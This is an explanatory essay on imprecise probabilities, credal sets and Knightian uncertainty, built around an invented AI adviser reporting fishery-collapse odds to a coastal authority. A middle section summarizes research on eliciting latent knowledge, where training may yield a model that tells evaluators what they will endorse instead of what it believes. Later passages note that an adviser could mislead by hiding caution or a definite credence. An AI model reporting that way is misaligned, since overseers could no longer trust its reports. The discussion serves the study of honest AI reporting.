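# Imprecise probabilities and Knightian uncertainty in AI reports about consequences

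## What an AI adviser is asked to say about a plan

Imprecise probability is a family of methods for stating how likely an event is without committing to one number. Instead of a 35 percent chance, a forecast may give a range, such as 10 to 60 percent, or a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. These methods suit cases where the evidence does not determine a single probability, and AI systems that people consult about plans will often face such cases. An AI adviser reports the likely consequences of a plan, and an overseer, the person or public body that reads the report, approves or rejects the plan.

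In an invented case, a coastal authority must choose between a full tidal barrier, a smaller barrier and no barrier. Much depends on whether the local fishery collapses within 50 years. The authority has given each outcome a utility, which is a score on a single scale where higher is better. The full barrier scores 100 if the fishery survives and −100 if it collapses. The smaller barrier scores 36 if the fishery survives and 16 if it collapses. Building nothing scores 20 either way. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chance of collapse is the same under all three plans. The authority asks its AI adviser for that chance. After reviewing the catch records, surveys and models, the adviser can defend any figure from 0.1 to 0.6.

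This kind of probability is a degree of belief, or credence. A figure of 0.35 expresses how strongly to expect this one collapse, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). It isn't a measured frequency, because nobody can count collapses over a long run of identical estuaries. Plans can then be ranked by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability of collapse, the full barrier has an expected utility of 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*. The smaller barrier has 36 − 20*p*, and no barrier has 20 whatever *p* is.

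| Plan | Utility if no collapse | Utility if collapse | Expected utility at *p* = 0.1 | at *p* = 0.35 | at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | 100 | −100 | 80 | 30 | −20 |
| Smaller barrier | 36 | 16 | 34 | 29 | 24 |
| No barrier | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The two barriers tie when *p* is about 0.356. An adviser that reports 0.35, the midpoint of its range, in effect chooses the full barrier, whereas 0.36 would favour the smaller one. The evidence doesn't favour either figure over the other, but the authority sees only the reported figure and can't tell that the choice of barrier depends on such a small difference.

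### Risk and uncertainty

Economists call the authority's predicament Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) sought to explain why business people make profits at all. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the rest. We can calculate the chance of throwing a six from how the die is made, and an insurer can estimate the chance that a building burns down from records of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the situation is so nearly unique that no useful table of past cases exists.

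The line between the two is not sharp, as Knight admitted, because nothing is wholly unique and a loose enough standard of similarity will always produce a class of cases. An adviser could tabulate other estuaries with barriers and fisheries, but would have to judge how far their record applies to this one. That judgement may account for most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.6.

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* describes a business man who forms an estimate and also estimates how far to trust it. His actions depend as much on that trust as on the estimate. This is almost a specification for the adviser's report, which would need to give both, whereas a lone figure of 0.35 conveys only the estimate.

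But Knight also gave a reason to think the single figure might be enough. In his example, an urn holds red and black balls in unknown numbers. Someone who has to bet on the next ball must act as if the chances were equal, even though another person may know that red balls outnumber black by three to one. More generally, Knight held that in a single, isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. He qualified this because people seldom see a decision as wholly isolated, and errors in one may offset errors in another. Still, the authority will build its barrier only once, so if Knight was right about single cases, it could treat the adviser's best guess like the odds on a die.

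### Ellsberg's two urns

Bets can test whether people treat unknown odds like known ones. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief is how ready a person is to act on it, so someone with a credence of 1/3 in an event would be willing to bet on it at 2 to 1. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage laid down axioms for rational choice and showed that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with one definite probability for each event. On this approach, an observer can measure the uncertainties Knight called unmeasurable by offering the right bets.

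Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes bets in which an observer cannot infer probabilities from most people's choices. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red. Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100 and a wrong one wins nothing. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but most prefer to draw from Urn II whether they are betting on red or on black.

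No single probability fits both preferences. Let *r* be the person's credence that a ball from Urn I is red. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red requires *r* < 0.5. The credence in black from Urn I is 1 − *r*, so preferring Urn II for the bet on black requires 1 − *r* < 0.5, or *r* > 0.5, which contradicts the first condition. Assigning a different utility to the $100 would not remove the contradiction, because all four bets carry the same prize and the same penalty. A small minority prefers Urn I for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Only people who are indifferent between the urns behave as if they had a single credence, namely 0.5, and Knight's remark about the urn describes these people.

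Ellsberg reported the pattern from informal questioning, and later laboratory experiments have produced more mixed results. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states of the world. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in some unknown proportion. The researchers calculated how much of the budget each person wasted, according to a given theory, through choices inconsistent with it. Under expected utility with one fixed probability for each state, 28.6 percent of the subjects wasted less than 10 percent. Under a broader class of theories, which lets a person consult several probability distributions at once, 68.2 percent did. The broader class is more flexible and cannot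 fit the choices worse, so only the size of the gap is informative.

In the same data, however, choices under unknown odds were about as consistent with expected utility as choices in a matching experiment where the subjects knew all the odds. Aversion to ambiguity was also mild on average and varied widely between individuals. An adviser therefore cannot assume that its overseer shares or lacks the majority's preference in Ellsberg's example.

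None of this proves that the preference is reasonable. Ellsberg reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to conclude that people need more drill in the axioms. Ellsberg himself claimed that many sensible people, after reflection, do not wish to obey them in cases like this. The dispute has limited bearing on how to design a report. Suppose one urn holds 100 balls, exactly 35 of them black, and another holds 100 balls, of which an unknown number between 10 and 60 are black. An adviser could report "0.35" as the probability of drawing a black ball from either. An overseer who cares about the difference, whether or not that is reasonable, needs to know which urn the adviser is describing.

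A well-meaning adviser can also mislead by building caution into its probabilities. Ellsberg observed that many people facing ambiguous odds act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. An authority may reasonably decide to be cautious in that way. But if the adviser does it on the authority's behalf, for example by raising its probability of collapse from 0.35 to 0.45, the authority cannot separate the evidence from the caution and may then add more caution of its own.

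### Training an adviser to report what it believes

So far we have assumed that the adviser acts in good faith. In practice developers have to train it to do so, and a forecast about a fishery 50 years from now is hard to train on because nobody can grade the answer. The general problem is how to train an AI system to report what it believes about matters that the people asking cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK.

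Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI model predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks good. But the model must in some way represent the swap or the tampering to predict that footage correctly. The developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

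Developers could add a component that answers questions, which the paper calls a reporter. The obvious way to train it, on easy scenes where people are sure of the answer, would give identical scores to two different kinds of reporter. The "direct translator" reports what the predictive model represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the footage would reach. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, which is the situation the developers were worried about. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

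More skilful labelling helps only partly. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the scenes truthfully. A reporter that imitated a single careless onlooker would then fail, but one that imitated the most thorough reasoning possible with human concepts would still pass, even though it would miss any tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

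*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It describes the training set-up with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for chance events, the AI agent's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows show what affects what. The agent has its own model of the same events. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it names the value that the agent's model makes most probable, given what the agent has observed. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99 percent record, and repeats one of their rare wrong calls, is honest but not truthful.

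The theorem has four conditions. First, the reward during training follows an evaluator's best guess about the right answer. Second, that guess is never wrong in the training situations. Third, it is wrong in at least one situation outside them. Fourth, the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, so for all the developers know, it could produce any one of them. Under these conditions, the method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than an honest one.

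The proof compares an agent that aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that aims to give the answer the evaluator will endorse. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals, so no amount of feedback on behaviour can be used to distinguish the two agents. Their answers differ when the evaluator makes a mistake.

This result concerns what training cannot guarantee. It does not give the odds of a bad outcome, and it does not cover methods that favour some capable agents over others, for instance by examining their internal workings. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. For example, if the fisheries experts who grade the adviser's practice answers regularly overlook slow declines, the adviser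 with the top marks will overlook them too.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations identify the true answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones. The result does not apply to the tidal barrier, because no observation available today settles whether the fishery will collapse.

A range of credences also fits the definition of honesty badly. If the adviser is asked whether the fishery will collapse and its credence is 0.1, the honest answer is "no". The honest answer is still "no" at 0.45, although the better plan changes from the full barrier to the smaller one somewhere between those two credences. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.6, the honest answer is "no" for some of the defensible credences and "yes" for others.

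Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define honesty for plain assertions, such as "the sun is shining", and note that a question about the agent's credence would call for a different definition. A simple amendment would count a reported probability as honest when it equals the probability in the agent's model, but this works only if the model contains such a probability. The paper represents the agent's beliefs by one definite causal model over the same variables that describe the real environment, and adopts its assumptions partly so that the agent's credences are always well defined. Christiano and colleagues likewise use a test case in which the predictive model computes a full probability distribution, and they consider only plain questions, such as where a diamond is, that a model answers wrongly despite having the information to answer correctly.

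In the fishery case, the adviser's evidence or beliefs may not fix a single probability. The adviser might have a definite credence of 0.35 even though its evidence gives no reason to prefer that number to 0.2 or 0.5. Or nothing in its workings might count as a single credence. What can the adviser honestly report in either case?

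## Forms an imprecise report can take

The adviser could use a credal set to report every probability of collapse that it can defend. For the tidal barrier, the set contains every distribution that gives collapse a probability *p* between 0.1 and 0.6 and survival a probability of 1 − *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs.

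### Lower and upper bounds

Let *M* be a credal set and *A* an event. The lower probability *L*(*A*) is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the event, and the upper probability *U*(*A*) is the largest:

*L*(*A*) = min *P*(*A*) and *U*(*A*) = max *P*(*A*), over all distributions *P* in *M*.

The lower probabilities determine the upper ones, and vice versa, because *U*(*A*) = 1 − *L*(not *A*). Collapse has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.6, so survival has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.9.

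Plans have bounds of the same kind. Let *f*(*ω*) be the utility of a plan when outcome *ω* occurs, and E*ₚ*(*f*) the plan's expected utility under a distribution *P*. Its lower and upper expectations are

*L*(*f*) = min E*ₚ*(*f*) and *U*(*f*) = max E*ₚ*(*f*), over all distributions *P* in *M*.

Probabilities are a special case, in which *f* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the barrier example every expected utility changes steadily with *p*, so the bounds are always at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6.

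| Plan or comparison | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | 100 − 200*p* | −20 | 80 |
| Smaller barrier | 36 − 20*p* | 24 | 34 |
| No barrier | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Full minus smaller | 64 − 180*p* | −44 | 46 |
| Full minus none | 80 − 200*p* | −40 | 60 |
| Smaller minus none | 16 − 20*p* | 4 | 14 |

The smaller barrier beats no barrier by at least 4 points under every distribution in the set. The full barrier may be as much as 46 points better than the smaller one or 44 points worse. An authority that calculated this second range by subtracting the separate plans' bounds would get −54 to 56. That range is too wide, because the subtraction uses a 60 percent chance of the fishery collapsing for one plan and a 10 percent chance for the other. It's therefore better for the adviser to calculate the bounds on each difference directly.

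### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the modern theory, used buying and selling prices to explain what it means to believe something to a degree between 0.1 and 0.6. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), he calls any reward that depends on an uncertain outcome a "gamble". The lower expectation of a gamble is the price below which a person is disposed to buy it, and the upper expectation is the price above which they are disposed to sell it. At prices in between, their beliefs don't commit them to buying or selling.

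Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose he knows that the urn holds no black balls but not how many are green. If he is cautious, he would pay up to 5,000 euros for the draw. After drawing a ball, but before looking at it, he would sell the prize only for more than 10,000.

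In the barrier example, someone with the adviser's credal set would give up any guaranteed utility below 24 points to get the smaller barrier, and would give up the smaller barrier for any guaranteed utility above 34. Building nothing guarantees 20, so they would choose the smaller barrier over building nothing. For the full barrier, the two thresholds are −20 and 80, so they would not be committed either way on choosing it over building nothing.

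Prices can also reveal a faulty report. If an adviser gave collapse a lower probability of 0.5 and survival a lower probability of 0.6, a person acting on the report would pay nearly 1.10 for a pair of tickets, one paying 1 point if the fishery collapses and the other paying 1 point if it survives. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses about 0.10 whatever happens. Walley's consistency requirement, called coherence, rules this out. When a person has a buying price for every gamble, coherence amounts to three rules:

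- *L*(*f*) is at least as high as the worst outcome of *f*.
- *L*(*cf*) = *cL*(*f*) for any positive number *c*.
- *L*(*f* + *g*) is at least *L*(*f*) + *L*(*g*).

The third rule uses an inequality because uncertainties can cancel. With the adviser's actual bounds, a ticket on collapse is worth buying for up to 0.1 and a ticket on survival for up to 0.4, but the pair is worth buying for up to 1, because one of the two tickets is certain to pay 1.

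According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, these buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expectations over some set of probability distributions (a credal set). An adviser can therefore reason with either prices or distributions without contradicting itself.

But different sets can lead to the same prices. Suppose one fisheries expert insists on 0.1, another insists on 0.6, and the adviser keeps only those two distributions. Every bound in the table stays the same. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, points out that adding all the mixtures of a set's members doesn't change the preferences the set supports. Theorists usually add them, which makes the set convex.

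Mixing can still introduce beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events independent. The first expert then puts the chance of both events happening at 1/9, and the second puts it at 4/9. An equal mixture of their views gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both together 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires. An adviser that reports the convex set should say separately that the experts agree the events are independent.

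### From a set to an interval to a midpoint

The interval for one outcome determines the whole convex set only when there are two possible outcomes. If a decision involves more than two, an authority that sees only intervals can miss a comparison that the adviser has already settled.

Suppose the authority must also put a sluice at either the north or the south end of the estuary, and each end has an oyster bed. The northern sluice scores 30 if the northern bed survives and 10 if it dies. The southern sluice scores 29 if the southern bed survives and 9 if it dies. The adviser reports that each bed's probability of dying is between 0.1 and 0.6. If *n* and *s* are these probabilities for the northern and southern beds, the northern sluice's expected score is higher by (30 − 20*n*) − (29 − 20*s*), or 1 − 20(*n* − *s*).

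The beds might hold the same species in the same water, so the adviser judges them equally likely to die but can't say how likely that is. Then *n* = *s* in every distribution in the set, and the northern sluice is always better by exactly 1 point. Or the beds might hold different species, with separate records that give no basis for comparing them. The set then includes a distribution with *n* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, where the northern sluice is 9 points worse, and one with the figures reversed, where it is 11 points better. Both sets produce the same two intervals, so the authority would know that the choice of site is settled only if the adviser also told it that the beds are equally likely to die.

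Walley has an example in which the credal set comes entirely from verbal judgements. A football fan thinks that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have a probability of 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has a probability of 1/2, while a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. At the last, all three results are equally likely. The intervals are therefore 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss.

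Those intervals alone do not preserve the fan's second judgement, that a win is at least as probable as a draw. They also allow distributions that violate it, such as 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. As a result, a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of −1/6 on the intervals, compared with 0 on the fan's own judgements.

Reducing each interval to its midpoint loses more. The midpoints in the football example are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24, so they aren't a probability distribution. A popular alternative is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the one spread as evenly as the constraints allow. Walley notes that this gives each result a probability of 1/3, the same as it would for someone who knew nothing about the match.

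In the barrier example, the midpoint is at least a legitimate probability. If the adviser reported only 0.35, the authority would see that the smaller barrier is 9 points better than no barrier and 1 point worse than the full barrier. It couldn't tell that the smaller barrier is better than no barrier across the adviser's whole range, but better than the full barrier in only part of it.

Lecture slides from the BFA Society (2025) list difficulty of elicitation among the reasons not to use full credal sets, and mention probability intervals as a simpler special case. An adviser with dozens of possible outcomes could hardly print every distribution it considers defensible. But it could give intervals for the main events and, if it knows the authority's utilities, bounds on the difference in expected utility between each pair of plans.

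### Two coins, both reported as 0.5

Many other statements about uncertainty look like imprecise probabilities. An example with two coins helps to tell them apart. Everyone knows that the first coin is fair. The second has an unknown bias, and nobody has ever tossed it. An adviser might give 0.5 as the probability of heads on the next toss of either coin.

| Kind of statement | Known fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
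|---|---|---|
| Point probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower and upper probability of heads | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the bias | Not needed | 0 to 1, for lack of data |
| Distribution over possible biases | All the weight on 0.5 | An even spread from 0 to 1, for example |
| Prediction interval for heads in 100 tosses (about 96 percent) | 40 to 60 | 2 to 98, given the even spread |
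| Credence in heads after one toss lands heads | 0.5 | 2/3, given the even spread |
| Degrees of possibility for heads and tails | None that fit | 1 and 1 |

A confidence interval estimates a fixed quantity from data. If someone tossed the second coin 100 times and got 50 heads, the usual 95 percent interval for its bias would run from about 0.40 to 0.60. The 95 percent means that the method would produce an interval containing the true bias in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The adviser's range of 0.1 to 0.6 has no such percentage attached. An overseer who mistook it for a confidence interval might wrongly conclude that the "true" probability had a 5 percent chance of lying outside it.

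A prediction interval gives a range for something people will later observe, such as a number of heads or the tonnage of next year's catch. It can be wide even when the probabilities are exact. A fair coin has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads on every toss, but 100 tosses could easily produce 42 heads or 57.

A probability distribution over probabilities, also called a second-order distribution, is harder to tell from a credal set because both contain many candidate values of *p*. But a second-order distribution also gives each candidate a weight, so anyone can average the candidates to get a single figure, which for the evenly spread coin is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who makes decisions with that average behaves just like someone who started with one number, and so can't have the preference for known odds that most people show with Ellsberg's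 urns. For the fishery, equal weights on 0.1 and 0.6 give an average of 0.35, but weights of three-quarters and one-quarter give 0.225, which favours the full barrier much more strongly. An adviser should supply weights only if it has evidence for them.

Leaving out degrees of reliability can also lose information. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed attaching one to each probability in a set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes their example of three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be evenly matched, so the reliable probabilities cluster around 0.5. In the second, nothing is known about the players. In the third, one player is known to be far better, but it isn't clear which, so the most reliable probabilities are near 0 and near 1. A plain convex set represents the second and third matches almost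 identically. An authority might well want to distinguish them, since a phone call to a tennis fan could reveal who the better player is in the third.

Two equal credences can differ in how easily new evidence changes them. With the even spread, a single head moves the credence for the unknown coin from 0.5 to 2/3, while the credence for the fair coin stays at 0.5. Philosophers call a credence that resists new evidence resilient. Some defenders of point probabilities argue that resilience already captures the difference between the two coins, so a range is unnecessary. Resilience is useful to know about, because an overseer who learns that the adviser's figure is fragile may decide to pay for another survey. But before either coin is tossed, both credences are 0.5, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin.

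Vague wording is different from unspecific wording. Saying that a coin's bias is "about 2/3" is vague but specific, whereas "between 2/3 and 1" has exact limits but is unspecific. An adviser that called the chance of collapse "moderate" would leave its reader to guess the limits. Experts disagree even about common words such as "probably". Walley takes it to mean a lower probability of at least 1/2, so that the speaker would accept an even-money bet. He criticises the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman for translating it as 0.9, which would commit the speaker to betting at odds of 9 to 1.

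Ranges can also be too exact. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) argues that most people's credences lack precise upper and lower limits, just as clouds lack precise edges, and recommends treating credal sets as imperfect models of belief. The adviser may have no good reason to end the fishery's range at 0.6 rather than 0.61, but often this won't matter. The smaller barrier is better than no barrier at any probability of collapse below 0.8, so the adviser could be quite wrong about the range's upper limit without affecting that comparison. If a limit is close to a point where the better plan changes, the adviser should say so.

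Possibility functions come from fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with inexact terms. A possibility function gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome at 1, and an event is as possible as its most possible outcome. Walley represents "Mary is young" by giving every age up to 15 a degree of 1 and then lowering the degree steadily to 0 at age 40. He shows that these degrees can serve as upper probabilities, but only of a restricted kind. When there are two outcomes, at least one must have an upper probability of 1. The unknown coin meets this condition, but the fair coin does not, because heads and tails both have an upper probability of 0.5. The fishery does not meet it either, because its upper probabilities are 0.6 for collapse and 0.9 for survival. If a reader treated 0.6 as the degree of possibility for collapse, the degree for survival would have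 to be 1, and the lower probability of collapse would drop from 0.1 to 0.

### Ignorance and indifference

An adviser that can't rank two plans may have judged them equally good, or may not know how they compare. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the first case indifference and the second indecision.

A small improvement to one plan can show whether the two are tied or the adviser can't say which is better. If the adviser gives a single probability at which the full and smaller barriers tie, adding 1 point to the smaller barrier's value, perhaps through a cheaper contractor, breaks the tie. If the adviser instead gives a range from 0.1 to 0.6, the full barrier's lead is between −44 and 46. The extra point shifts this to between −45 and 45, and the adviser still can't say which plan is better.

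The mathematical definitions are similar. *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, calls two actions equivalent if the lower and upper expectations of the difference between them are both 0. It calls them incomparable if neither action's advantage over the other has a lower expectation of 0 or more. Suppose one bet pays 1 point on heads, another pays 1 point on tails, and each pays nothing if it loses. The bets are equivalent for the fair coin, because their expected difference is exactly 0. They are incomparable for the unknown coin, because their expected difference can be anything from −1 to 1.

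Small improvements lead to different patterns of choice in the two cases. This is a good answer to some behaviourists, who say the distinction is empty because people have to choose in the end and whatever they choose counts as what they prefer. The distinction also affects what an authority should do next. If two plans are equally good, it can toss a coin. If the adviser doesn't know which is better, a mistake could lose 44 points or more, and further research may be worth the money.

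### Two readings of a credal set

An adviser that reports a probability of 0.1 to 0.6 for collapse may have a definite credence, say 0.35, and give a range because it can't identify that credence exactly or wants to convey caution. Or it may have no definite credence in collapse.

Lyon illustrates the contrast, which he credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi, with two questions. The first is how likely 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are to produce exactly 425 heads. Someone with five seconds to answer might say "less than 1 percent", although a formula gives the exact figure. The second is how likely a ball drawn from an urn is to be blue, if the urn holds 30 black balls and 70 that are red or blue in an unknown proportion. More time to think won't narrow the range of 0 to 0.7, because the missing information is how many of the balls are blue.

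The statistician I. J. Good is often read as holding that each person has a precise probability function but can consult it only indirectly, as if it were in a black box. Levi thought that a person could reflect clearly and deliberately and still decline to give a number, because the evidence didn't warrant one. Walley also rejects the idea that a range must contain a hidden true value. He observes that historians can say Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC, but no single moment within those limits is the correct date of his life.

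Much of the mathematics holds under either reading, including every bound in the barrier table. The definition of independence is an exception. If there is a hidden distribution, two events are independent if they are independent under that distribution. If there isn't one, Walley counts them as independent when learning whether either one occurred would leave the lower and upper probabilities of the other unchanged. The two definitions can produce different bounds for the same problem.

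The philosopher Katie Steele has argued that credal sets make the majority's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem reasonable only if people really lack a definite credence. A person with a hidden credence would do best to follow it, and no single credence fits preferring to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins.

If the adviser has a credence of 0.35 that it hasn't stated, the authority might learn the number by asking more questions or examining the adviser's internal workings. If the adviser has no definite credence, only more evidence about the fishery can narrow the range. An adviser that has a definite credence could also mislead the authority by reporting only the range, since the authority might conclude that the adviser has none.

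It could avoid this by giving both a point estimate and a range, and labelling them: "My own estimate is 0.35, but I could defend anything from 0.1 to 0.6." Lyon favours a model of this kind, in which a point credence and a credal set describe different aspects of one belief, and presents evidence that combining the two can make a group's pooled estimates more accurate. An adviser without a definite credence should give only the range, because any point estimate it gave would be made up.

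## Whether evidence can fail to support a single number

On the traditional view of probability, every rational belief has an exact strength, so an adviser without a definite credence that the fishery will collapse is making a mistake. Defenders of imprecise belief think the adviser may be responding correctly to its evidence.

### The argument from unspecific evidence

Their argument has three premises:

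1. A belief should be as definite as the evidence for it, and no more.
2. Some evidence is too thin or too conflicting to favour one probability over its neighbours.
3. In those cases, any single number says more than the evidence does.

So a rational belief based on such evidence will be imprecise. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends the first premise by saying that sharp evidence warrants an exact attitude and fuzzy evidence warrants a fuzzy one at best. Levi thought that people may decline to give a number, and also that in many situations a rational person ought not to have one.

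Adam Elga, also a philosopher, gives an example of thin evidence. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see what could favour a probability of 0.44 that the next object is toothpaste over 0.21 or 0.78. Evidence can also be plentiful but support opposite conclusions, as in a trial where both sides have a detailed and convincing case. The fishery's range of 0.1 to 0.6 could come from having too few surveys or from having many that disagree. The adviser should say which, because the range is the same in both cases.

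The philosopher James Joyce illustrates the third premise with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over every possible bias treats every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. They therefore give fewer than 17 heads a probability of 17/101, or about 0.168. The probability that a fair die lands on one is 1/6, or about 0.167, so they must prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on the die landing on one. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to call the opposite choice a mistake.

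Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the evidence might leave open which precise credence is right without requiring an imprecise one. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in a pair that is borderline neon yellow. It may be unsettled whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I must pay you in some unsettled way. The analogy is weaker for reports, though, because I can only pay or not pay, whereas an adviser can decline to choose between 0.2 and 0.5 and say so.

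Another objection is that evidence always supports one number, and that people use ranges only because they can't work it out. If so, a sufficiently powerful AI adviser would never need a range. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, considers a reasoner with unlimited computing power. It would still have to assign probabilities to rival theories of the world before seeing any evidence. The usual advice is to favour simpler theories, but it isn't obvious whether a physics with more particles and fewer forces is simpler than one with fewer particles and more forces. One formal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the observations, but that length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but it can still affect decisions made with limited data. More computing power might therefore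 narrow the adviser's range without reducing it to a point.

Carr answers the third premise by arguing that a precise credence gives information about the believer, as a blood pressure reading does, and none about the coin. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 can consistently say that they have no idea what the coin's bias is and doubt that it is fair. They can also be unsure whether their evidence justifies preferring the coin to the die in Joyce's bet.

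This is a good reply to the charge that precise believers pretend to know the bias. But on what Carr calls the most conservative view of action, people should act on their credence, whatever doubts they have about it. The person in Joyce's example would still bet on the coin for an advantage of 1 in 606. Likewise, an adviser with a credence of 0.35 would still recommend the full barrier because of a 1-point lead. If its report gave only the number, the authority wouldn't learn about the adviser's doubts.

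### When a small fact doesn't settle the matter

DiGiovanni is mainly interested in the distant consequences of actions, and uses the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It might also let computing power build up for a sudden jump in capabilities, or give an advantage to less careful developers. After much thought, someone might defend any probability from 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause would make a global catastrophe less likely. DiGiovanni offers this only as an illustration, and isn't confident that beliefs about a pause should be this imprecise.

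Now suppose an open letter calling for a pause grows from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If this person gives any weight to the signatories' opinion, the increase is a slight reason to favour the pause. Like the extra point from a cheaper contractor, it would break an exact tie but needn't settle an undecided comparison. Philosophers call such a small favourable fact a mild sweetening.

Suppose that, in the barrier example, a new survey finds plenty of young fish, and that this result is 1.2 times as likely if the fishery is going to survive as if it is going to collapse. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then divides the odds of collapse by 1.2. Applying the rule to every distribution in the adviser's credal set changes the range for the probability of collapse from 0.1 to 0.6 into about 0.08 to 0.56. The new range still includes about 0.356, the probability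 at which the two barriers tie, so the survey isn't enough to settle the choice between them.

Evidence would settle the choice in favour of the full barrier if it were about 2.7 times as likely when the fishery survives as when it collapses, and in favour of the smaller barrier if it were about 5 times as likely when the fishery collapses. But an adviser with a point credence of 0.36 would switch from the smaller barrier to the full one on evidence only 1.02 times as likely when the fishery survives.

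The survey still counts, because it has moved the whole range, and six independent surveys of that strength would settle the matter. It may seem odd that the sixth survey would turn "can't say" into a firm answer when the fifth did not. DiGiovanni accepts that an ideal reasoner would have such an exact threshold, but says that for people the threshold is vague.

Insensitivity to small facts also affects which research is worth paying for. If the choice depends partly on catch records that someone can analyse and partly on changes in ocean currents that nobody can predict, a thorough analysis of the records may not make the choice any easier. If an adviser reports the factors of 2.7 and 5, the authority can use them to judge, before paying for a study, whether it could settle the choice.

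### Are the ends of a range any less arbitrary?

Carr's main objection to imprecise credences is that they are arbitrary too. Suppose the evidence about the stranger's bag supports no single number, and the right response is the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Nothing in the evidence seems to favour that range over one from 0.2 to 0.80001. Evidence too unclear to determine a single number also seems too unclear to determine the two end points of a range.

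Carr considers three ways out for defenders of ranges. One is to say that several ranges are equally reasonable, but defenders of point credences can say the same about points, and the argument for ranges then loses its force. Another is to insist on the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. Objective chances are almost never known, so nearly every uncertain belief would become completely uninformative.

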